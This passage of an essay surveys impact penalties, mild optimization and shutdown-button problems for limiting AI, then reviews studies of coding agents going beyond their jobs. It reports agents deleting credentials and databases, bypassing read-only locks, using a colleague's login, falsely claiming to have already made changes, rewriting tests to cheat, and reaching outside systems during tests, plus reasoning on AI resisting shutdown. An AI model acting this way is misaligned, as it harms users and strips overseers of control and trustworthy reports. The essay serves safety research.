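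*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that adjusts λ while the AI works, with a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Such a guarantee suits an assistant that makes many small mistakes better than it suits an AI that might release the machines once. Restraint also makes an AI less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a penalty on favours that harmed an absent team made AI agents safer to work with, partly because they did fewer favours.

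### When every plan changes everything

The formula needs a way to measure impact, and the obvious ones fail. In the MIRI talk, Yudkowsky first tries counting how many things in the AI's model of the world an action disturbs. This seems to work while the model is crude, but it fails once the AI learns about gravity, because every action then disturbs everything and gets the same penalty. For example, when Yudkowsky holds out his hand, the Moon accelerates towards his hand by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared.

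He then tries adding up how far each particle ends up from where it would have been after the null action. This makes the hand's effect on the Moon suitably tiny, but the weather is chaotic, so a small disturbance today can make next year's weather completely different. Even the painters' driving and breathing will leave all the air molecules in different places, so the measure gives the AI little reason not to put them wherever it chooses.

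Suppose such effects raise the impact of every plan except doing nothing to 1,000. The painters now score 0.99 − 1,000λ, and the machines score 0.999999 − 1,000λ. The machines are ahead by 0.009999 whatever λ is, so the painters never win. If λ is above about 0.001, the AI does nothing, and if λ is lower, it releases the machines. If designers slowly reduced the penalty, the AI would do nothing for a long time, and its first action would be to release the machines.

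If doing nothing also has an impact of 1,000, perhaps because an idle computer warms the air, every plan loses the same amount and the penalty has no effect.

This failure may come late, like the loss of restraint that Soares predicts, because the AI may learn the extra physics only after passing every test.

Some penalties fail in the opposite way, by growing without limit. Someone once wrote a proposed penalty on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero, which alarmed Yudkowsky. An AI with that penalty would work on making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller and never paint the cars.

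### Air pressure in Dhaka

Armstrong and Levinstein try to define impact in a way that mostly excludes the effects of chaos. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never turned on. The signal that turns it on passes through something, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare the worlds it expects if the signal arrives (X) with those it expects if it doesn't (¬X).

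One of their definitions uses millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the closing prices in Shanghai and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. If V is a full set of readings, the impact is

R = max over V of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

This is the largest amount by which starting the AI changes the probability of any set of readings. An unpredictable hurricane adds little, because the AI assigns it about the same probability whether or not the AI is started. The AI only estimates the measurements, so nobody has to take them. They can include things people don't care about, such as Io, as long as they are so numerous and varied that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them.

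An AI that had already taken over could defeat this measure by setting all the readings to their expected values. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore intend the measure to stop the AI before it begins.

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose some less concrete definitions of low impact. One measures how much the news that someone started the AI would change the expected success of any goal in a large collection. Another equates low impact with being hard to detect. If no trace remains of somebody who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. Similarly, an observer fifty years from now should need a great deal of evidence to tell whether a low-impact AI ever ran. A third compares only the overall shapes of the two probability distributions, on the theory that a powerful AI would make the future unusually predictable. They admit that an AI might preserve the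 shape while still producing a future with the wrong contents.

All of this depends on what the AI can predict, which is reasonable but leaves gaps. A careless version would let the AI release a poison as long as it couldn't tell who would drink it. Naiff and Goel also note that the AI would have a reason to tamper with its world model to lower its predicted impact.

### Two AIs and a backup plan

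Even an accurate measure of side effects can reward the wrong behaviour, because an AI can do a great deal to keep the measured change small. Researchers call this offsetting. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient dies anyway, so that the death statistics are the same as they would have been without the cure. The AI that paints the cars might edit people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

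An AI might also freeze everything it can reach, or spread across galaxies to keep each object near where it would have been after the null action. It could build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturbed the weather. In these cases, a penalty meant to make the AI modest leads it to need control over nearly everything.

Armstrong noticed a different problem that arises when two AIs share a task and each will take over if the other stops. Each calculates that the cars will turn pink whatever it does, so it counts its own impact as almost zero. Together they can still release the machines and change the whole world. A single AI might even build a second one as a backup so that it can discount its own impact in the same way.

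Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch and observe that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

### People will notice

Turning the cars pink will make people gasp and ask what happened to their cars, as everyone expects. The task could also result in the machines continuing to copy themselves and eating some bystanders.

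An AI that counts the consequences of the cars being pink as side effects has a reason to hide the paint. If its designers exempt everything that follows from finishing the job, they also exempt the effects on bystanders. If they exempt only the acceptable consequences, someone has to judge which ones are acceptable, and the designers chose to measure the size of side effects to avoid making that judgement.

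One possible solution is to exempt typical consequences. Most ways of painting a car cause people to notice, and very few kill anyone. But people who asked the AI to shut down a nuclear power station would want it to prevent a release of radioactivity if it could, even if most ways of shutting the station down released some.

Measuring impact by size has the same problem. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument that an AI's work could slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is the amount of mass moved, this shift counts as far worse than killing every human. To rank the two correctly, the measure has to reflect what people care about.

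This supports the objection to the strawberry task that designers can't define a limited impact without knowing something about values. But they may still need much less than a full account of human values. Naiff and Goel give several reasons for this besides the point about Gandhi and Hitler. The measure has to be accurate only for small impacts, because the AI should avoid large ones anyway. The measure can also err towards caution and use crude substitutes. For example, it may count the disappearance of the Moon as a large change, even if nobody cares about the Moon for its own sake, because so much else would change with it.

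They also suggest counting an act as high-impact if it is high-impact for anyone. That rule is sensible for most purposes but unworkable here, because one owner who was very attached to a grey car could keep the AI from starting.

More modestly, an impact measure could help people check plans. Users could approve a few consequences beforehand, such as people noticing the paint, and tell the AI to keep all other effects small. Or the AI could sort a plan's effects by size and show people the largest. The measure could then be fairly rough, as long as it never ranked a huge effect near the bottom.

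### Letting the good effects through

A low-impact AI may limit its actions so much that it does no good. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that people can't list all the bad effects in advance but often know exactly which good effect they want, so they can make an exception for it.

The simplest exception is for what the AI writes. Its designers let it send one message and exempt the contents from the penalty, which still applies to everything else the AI does. This closes the other routes by which it could affect the world, but the message could still be dangerous.

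A second method exempts a chosen result from the low-impact requirement. The AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is never turned on, a random process picks one instead. Later the owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. Without the AI, the chosen stock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The AI has to keep its impact low compared with the worlds in which the random pick did best, so it can raise the chance of picking the best stock but not do much else. Armstrong and Levinstein call this method a "probability pump".

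The third method uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth. A low-impact AI wouldn't save the planet, since that would be a very large impact. Alice works out only the horizontal coordinate, and her impact is measured only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right answer changes almost nothing. Bob works out the vertical coordinate, and his impact is measured only in worlds where Alice is off. Because both are in fact on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

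This works only while neither AI can see the other. If they are robots that can walk around, each has to act as if the other is off even while watching it work, and nobody can predict what they will do next.

None of these methods is well suited to painting every car pink. The first would give people written advice about painting, which they presumably don't need. The second works only for results that might have happened anyway, and the world's cars will not all turn pink by chance.

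### Keeping options open

Other researchers measure side effects by the options an action removes, rather than by how much matter it moves. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase to save a few steps with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out both, but a penalty can deter the shortcut and still allow the omelette, because the omelette earns a much larger reward.

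Their measure starts with reachability. R(x; y) is 1 if the AI is already in state y and 0 if it can never get there from state x. If the fastest route takes *n* steps, R(x; y) is γⁿ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. (If the number of steps is uncertain, the AI uses the average value of γⁿ for its best route.) Relative reachability compares the actual state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

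The sum runs over all N possible states z, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability.

An older measure depended only on whether the AI could get back to the baseline. It gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so a robot that had broken one had no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability improves on this by raising the penalty with each broken vase. Suppose each vase is either whole or broken, nothing else varies, and γ is 1, so that only permanent losses count. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, and breaking two puts three quarters out of reach. Each vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the hundredth adds almost nothing.

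How well an AI avoids side effects depends a lot on the baseline it measures them against. If it compares the world with the way it started, it may snatch a plate of sushi from a diner, because eating is irreversible. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

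The AI then has to look ahead, because some effects take time. A self-replicating machine, for example, does hardly anything in its first second. Doing nothing can also be harmful. If the AI is driving on a winding road, taking no action leads to a crash, and spilling coffee over the seats seems negligible by comparison. Handing the wheel to a person might be a better default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a related proposal by Kosoy, who compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human.

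Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI a set of extra goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could do at extra goal *i* if it took action a in state s and then did its best, and ∅ is the null action:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

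Here R(s, a) is the reward for the main task. The division keeps the size of the penalty from depending on the units the designers used for the extra goals.

Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, so the AI avoids spilling it even if nobody has mentioned floors. An action that interferes with many goals probably also interferes with the one the designers should have specified.

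Turner and colleagues' penalty counts gains as well as losses in the AI's ability to pursue goals. Suppose people will shut the AI down unless it stops them. Stopping them would preserve its ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty that counted only losses would not apply to this, but theirs counts it as a large change.

This looks more promising for painting the cars than measuring particles does. A change in the weather hardly affects what the AI can do, while an army of self-replicating machines affects it enormously. But the measure covers only the AI's own options, so a pedestrian's death counts only as far as it helps or hinders the extra goals.

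Paralysis also remains possible. Suppose the main task is worth 1 and the episode ends when the AI completes it. The AI can't pursue any of the extra goals after that, so the penalty divided by the scaling term is 1. The AI therefore scores 1 − λ for finishing, and it never finishes if λ is more than 1.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a reason for caring about options. They imagine a person who will eventually tell the AI its true goal. They prove that until then, the AI does best by balancing the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue a range of goals later. They also warn that an AI that tries to keep its own options open may stop people from correcting it.

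Naiff and Goel describe Armstrong's argument that an AI can escape a limit on its own power by building another AI that it doesn't control, because the second AI's power doesn't count as the first one's. Persuading a person to do the work might also get around the limit.

In its exact form, relative reachability requires the AI to compare every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues also acknowledge that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest giving those states more weight, perhaps with weights that the AI learns from human feedback. The measure would then depend on people's values again.

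### Not trying so hard

An AI with an impact penalty still optimizes its score as hard as it can. It may look for strange ways to reduce its measured impact in the twentieth decimal place, and this search is how it will find any flaw in the measure. Arbital's *Mild optimization* proposes an AI that paints the cars, gets the impact fairly low, and then stops.

The obvious candidate is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose it requires an expected success of at least 0.95. The human painters qualify with 0.99, but the machines also qualify, so the rule gives no reason to choose the painters.

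A satisficer may not stay a satisficer either. If it can rewrite itself, it might become a maximiser, an AI that always takes the highest-scoring plan. A maximiser would very probably get the cars painted, so becoming one is also good enough. Yudkowsky calls a satisficer reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that it can approve of staying as it is but also of becoming something else. Arbital's *Other-izing* finds the same fault in a "meliorizer", which changes its plan only for a better one, because becoming a maximiser might well be better.

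Someone clever and lazy enough might build a machine to do the job because that takes less effort than doing it themselves, without considering how much effort the machine will put in.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed, may be more stable. It considers the outcomes that might have come about without it and chooses at random from, say, the best 1 percent. This makes any outcome at most 100 times as likely as it would have been otherwise. If self-replicating machines had a one in a million chance of appearing without the quantilizer, it would raise that to no more than one in 10,000. A quantilizer also has no reason to turn itself into a maximiser, since that would narrow the future too much.

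Unfortunately, the same limit applies to good outcomes. Without an AI, the chance that every car on Earth turns pink is much lower than one in a million, so a quantilizer would probably leave most cars the color they are.

### Stopping halfway

An off switch would help with many of these problems, but switching off the car-painting AI would leave its machines running, just as stopping Mickey's broom would leave the other brooms it has made running.

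For this reason, Arbital proposes abortable plans. The AI would build every machine, and every copy that a machine makes, with a way to destroy itself on command. At any moment, the combined impact of the work done so far and an abort would have to be small. This requires an acceptable measure of impact, so the earlier problems remain. The proposal also leaves open what an abort should do about half a billion cars that are already pink. Repainting them would bring the world closer to its original state, but people who press an abort button usually want the AI to stop painting.

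The AI must also not interfere with the shutdown button. It has a reason to prevent a shutdown if it expects a lower score afterwards, and a reason to trick people into pressing the button if it expects a higher one. Researchers at MIRI tried adding a correction, θ, that makes the best expected score the same whether or not the button is pressed. This was equivalent to telling the AI that nobody would ever press the button. The AI wouldn't tamper with the button on purpose, but it would accept an update that deleted the button as useless code, or build helpers that ignored it.

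### Asking people which effects they mind

In his comments on Arbital, Christiano suggested treating the order to paint the cars as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn from this to avoid them, without anyone having to write down a definition of impact.

Christiano argued that this should work at least as well as a separate impact measure. Suppose an AI can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big. If 1 percent of big changes are important, it can treat every big change as having a 1 percent chance of being important, and act or ask accordingly. If it is bad at predicting people, it will be unsure about many changes, and if it responds to uncertainty correctly, it will be careful about all of them. He also pointed out that in machine learning, learned solutions have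 generally beaten handwritten ones.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could test this in time. A simple system might seem to have learned perfectly because its tests resembled its training. Its designers would discover that it hadn't only when a much more capable system thought of a plan unlike any that people had judged. If low impact had a simple core that people understood, they would know what the AI had learned and could be more confident about what it would do next.

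He also worried that the AI might raise more questions than people could check. Suppose ten people can each make 4 careful checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If a step that might be catastrophic ranks 1,000th on the AI's list of concerns, nobody will look at it.

Even so, Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches. Krakovna and colleagues also expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable than learning from human oversight, because it is unclear how well an AI would apply what it learned to new settings. They think the two could work together, though. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, but warn that the AI may learn to fool the classifier.

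Christiano seems right that the judgement has to come from people, since a measure of size alone can't distinguish surprising a car owner from killing one. But people can only rate the plans they see and understand. They can easily reject a plan that floods the workshop, but it is much harder to reject one that a cleverer AI has designed to look harmless. Christiano named such plans as the main change in circumstances that worried him.

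## AI agents given small, bounded jobs

People now routinely give AI agents small jobs, though nobody has given an AI a job as large as painting the world's cars pink. An agent is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and able to do many unrelated kinds of task, with tools for running commands, editing files and going online. It could do much more than the job it is given. If it does only that job, either its aim is narrow or something around it prevents it from doing more. The confinement claim is therefore easy to test on a small scale, by giving an agent a bounded job and counting how often it does something else.

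### Vases, then living cells

Researchers first tested side-effect penalties in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares, where a trained agent has to reach a goal without, for example, breaking a vase. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes these worlds as limited because there were only a handful of them, each had one possible side effect, and the damage happened immediately.

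*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks around this grid doing jobs, in levels generated at random. Cells next to it can't come to life or die, so it can wreck a moving pattern just by walking up to it. A small disturbance can spread for a long time.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave an agent four SafeLife tasks and penalized it for changing how well it could pursue an extra goal. One randomly generated goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects. It still completed its tasks with modest overhead, so the penalty did not leave it idle.

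This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a rule that doesn't depend on human values, because a random goal contains no information about those values. However, the agent avoided many side effects but not all of them, and the worst damage it could do was to spoil a pattern on a grid. Language-model agents work where people keep things they need, and they usually get their instructions in English, without a penalty term.

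### Tidying a folder

Suppose you ask a coding agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to a project. The fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this job to four agent programs, and three deleted the login details.

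An AI agent's action is called overeager if it changes something or reads something sensitive without the user's explicit or implied authorisation. An agent told to tidy a folder, for example, may do that job well but misjudge which files somebody still needs, so even this small job involves judgments about what people value.

Larger versions of this mistake have already happened. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the coding company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task in July 2025. In 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor was working on a migration for PocketOS when it erased the company's production database, along with the backup stored on the same volume.

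*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects complaints of this sort from public posts. Of 3,607 reports, 43.4 percent describe overeager behaviour and 17.2 percent describe destructive actions, and some describe both. About four in five involved no real damage or an easily recoverable loss, while 3.4 percent involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about tasks that agents complete correctly, so the reports don't show how often agents go wrong.

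Qu and colleagues built 500 test jobs. Each contains several traps, automatic checks that go off if the agent does something out of scope. An agent can finish every job without setting off a trap, and a scripted reckless agent always sets off more traps than a scripted cautious one. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one trap went off, for three models that the researchers ran inside all four programs.

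| Program | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

These rates are probably a little high. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the alarms were false, all in one type of scenario, and the checks had missed nothing.

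The most striking comparison is between the first row and the last. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1 percent in OpenHands. It is the same model with the same training. The difference is that OpenHands stops and asks before it continues, while the other three programs let the agent carry on. (Claude Code also has a permission gate, which Qu and colleagues left off, so users who have it on may get fewer surprises.)

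The paralysis objection predicts that an AI that keeps asking won't get much done. The results here show little sign of that, since OpenHands also completed the largest share of its jobs. But Qu and colleagues left out the OpenHands runs that timed out, and some of those could have timed out while waiting for an answer. I would therefore not be surprised if asking hinders agents more than the table suggests.

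### Saying where the job ends

Users can also write down what the agent may touch. Qu and colleagues prepared two versions of each of 76 jobs, which differed only in whether they included a statement of the authorised scope. In Claude Code, removing the statement raised the overeager rate from 0 to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 percent with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Sonnet 4.6.

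*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, takes this as a sign that the agent follows the stated scope rather than working out the limits from the job itself. That may be too harsh, since people also behave better when told the limits. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points with GLM-4.6 when Qu and colleagues varied the wording, the files and the traps at the same time. Stating the scope seems to help a lot with some jobs and very little with others.

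In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off at a natural break, and had another AI model play the user and the computer from then on. This made the tests hard to tell from real work. In 900 tests, no agent stated outright that it was being tested, and only five raised the possibility.

In one scenario, the user asked only questions, such as why a program was slow. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, edited files anyway in 31 of 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Some of these edits changed only comments or notes, so not all of them would annoy a user much.

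In another scenario, the agent's own login stopped working and a colleague's was within reach. The agents used the colleague's login in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, although in some sessions they never came across it. In one of the worst cases, DeepSeek submitted work under the colleague's name. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the work, it used the colleague's account again to do so.

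The third scenario required a change to a read-only file. Each of the three models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. Some of this may have an innocent explanation, since a file can be locked simply because its settings are wrong, but that doesn't explain every case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found a further lock that someone had evidently set on purpose, described removing it as a routine step, and never locked the file again.

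Lim and Neo then added a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it wrote in its reasoning, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it." In another, it tried to unlock the file, reread the rule, left the file alone and put the change somewhere else. It is unclear from the rule whether this was what the user wanted or defeated the purpose of the lock.

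### Cheating is a different failure

An agent cheats when it gets credit for a job without properly doing it. It causes a side effect when it changes something that the job didn't call for. An agent can do either without the other. If it has to make a program pass its tests, it could cheat by rewriting the tests, which may affect nothing else. Or it could repair the program properly but delete a colleague's work along the way.

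Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little.

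Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes some side effects. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent did free up the space, so this looks more like the case of the folder with the login details than like rewriting a test. A low cheating score is therefore mildly reassuring about side effects too, but they still need to be counted separately.

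Cheating matters to the narrow-task reply mostly because it bears on whether people can specify success and check it. The robot that held its block in front of the camera cheated in this sense, and modern agents have more ways to do so. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

Written rules also help, up to a point. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the cheating that remained shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the system that ran the test. An AI forbidden one shortcut may take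 another, as Armstrong and Levinstein warned about lists of prohibitions.

### Do agents know when they go too far?

Newer models seem to be improving, though not steadily. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office tests. Lim and Neo recount a case from OpenAI's report in which a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running, and the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart the job.

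In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview but better than most older Claude models. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 while it was taking reckless or destructive actions for a user, and concluded that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive.

Mythos 5 apparently understood its user well enough and overstepped anyway. More capable models will presumably understand their users better, but that would be enough to confine them only if agents overstepped solely because they misread their users. Christiano's proposal, in which an AI learns which steps its user would approve of, works only if the AI also acts on what it has learned.

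The largest improvements in these experiments came from cruder methods that need neither a definition of impact nor a theory of human values. Sonnet 4.6 presumably understands a request to tidy a folder equally well in Claude Code and in OpenHands, but it did far less damage in the program that stopped to ask. Two models that had ignored a lock nearly every time left it alone after someone wrote a sentence about it.

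They do need a person, however. Whoever writes the rule has to know which files matter, and whoever answers the agent's question has to decide whether the old leftover can go. The user therefore makes the value judgement instead of the AI. This works well for a folder, but less well as the job grows and the user understands less of what the agent is asking about.

### When the agent can reach the internet

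Another way to keep an agent to its job is to block its access to everything else, much as one defender of the strawberry task wanted to put the AI in a sealed room. Several incidents in 2026 showed how this can go wrong.

In one UK AISI test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a bounded job whose success was easy to check. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was their normal practice then, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

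Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may think the company it is attacking is imaginary. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of a broad aim than they first appear, but they are good evidence that containment can't be relied on unless someone has checked it.

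Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from an internal environment that OpenAI had thought secure. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty such incidents had created.

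### From folders to strawberries

It is hard to know how much of this applies to an AI that could duplicate a strawberry, partly because small tests usually miss rare failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 jobs, a test of 500 jobs has only about a 5 percent chance of catching it. Even the models that obeyed Lim and Neo's rule in all 100 sessions might still break it in up to about 3 percent of sessions. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents like its four and found no others as serious. Few outside testers could search on that scale, and searching transcripts afterward can't prevent a disastrous first failure.

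Agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's reviewers concluded that this suspicion had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse. Tests that start from real sessions reduce this problem for coding jobs, but no such sessions exist for a task like duplicating a strawberry.

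An agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group, either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Thirty-four percent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. If a large job needs many agents, people will have to test the group as well as its members.

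Greater ability also makes each lapse more harmful. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model up to that point and also the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It could do more harm when it went wrong, and its methods were harder for people to follow. An overeager agent with access to a folder can delete it, but the same failure rate would be much more serious in an agent that can design new organisms.

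Finally, Qu and colleagues could set traps only for actions they had thought of beforehand. This is reasonable for a folder of five files, where a person can list nearly everything that might go wrong. But an AI that knows how to do things its overseers don't will have options nobody listed, and it can use one of them and still get a perfect score on the traps.

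## Proving a mathematical theorem

Proving a theorem is probably the best candidate for a useful task with a small value footprint. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is true or false regardless of what anyone wants. An AI proving it doesn't have to guess at people's preferences, such as which files somebody still needs. The task ends when the AI has a correct proof, and a fairly small computer program can check whether a proof is correct.

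### How a computer checks a proof

A proof in a journal leaves out steps that expert readers can fill in. A formal proof leaves out nothing. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This involves so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer. The most popular program for it among mathematicians is Lean, which works roughly like this:

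1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof in the same language. Each step has to use a rule of logic, a definition or a theorem that already has a proof.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps with no gaps between them.
4. A small component called the kernel checks every elementary step. If they all follow, and they lead to the original statement, Lean accepts the proof. If any step fails, Lean reports an error.

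*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses a very simple example, the theorem that 2 = 2. Someone who has no proof yet can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean will temporarily treat the goal as proved. A real proof uses the rule that everything equals itself. No rule proves 2 = 3, so the only way to "prove" it is to leave in a "sorry" or add a false assumption. People therefore check finished proofs for both.

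The kernel can check a proof without matching the ability of whoever found it. This is a large advantage over the strawberry task, where people would have to slice up the fruit or trust the AI's own measurements. The kernel also catches mistakes that experts miss. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on open problems, a little under half of them with Lean code. It has since withdrawn three because of a sign error, and none of those three had been checked in Lean.

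### What can still go wrong

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions to ask before believing a proof checked in Lean, especially one written by an AI. Does the formal statement match the theorem people had in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not a different one? And does it depend on a bug in the checker?

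A human has to judge whether the two statements match. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI could never prove that version, so somebody would notice the mistake. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, because the AI would produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

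Some statements are much harder to check than others. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) announced a public registry of Lean proofs, partly because readers who don't know Lean have trouble making these checks themselves.

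Checkers have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models found several that year, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, and that some people feared an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had not yet seen an AI try this without being asked. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as set theory is sound, which mathematicians generally assume already.

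### Alice's box

Yudkowsky imagined a machine of this kind years before anyone could build a good one. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue in which Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that each restriction also has a downside. An AI that can build its own nanotechnology might protect the world from other superintelligent AIs. If an AI that only answers questions is 99.9 percent as hard to build as that one, Bob doesn't think it is worth building instead. And if people use it to ask for the design of the nanotechnological AI, they still have the problem they started with.

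So Alice accepts tighter limits. She would seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers, and limit each answer to a few bits. She would ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. Bob asks how anyone could trust the answer, since an AI with the wrong goals could steer the future even by choosing between two policies.

Alice's last design is an AI that only proves theorems people have chosen in advance. The theorems are in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The AI sends its proof to a verifier, the verifier outputs a single 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

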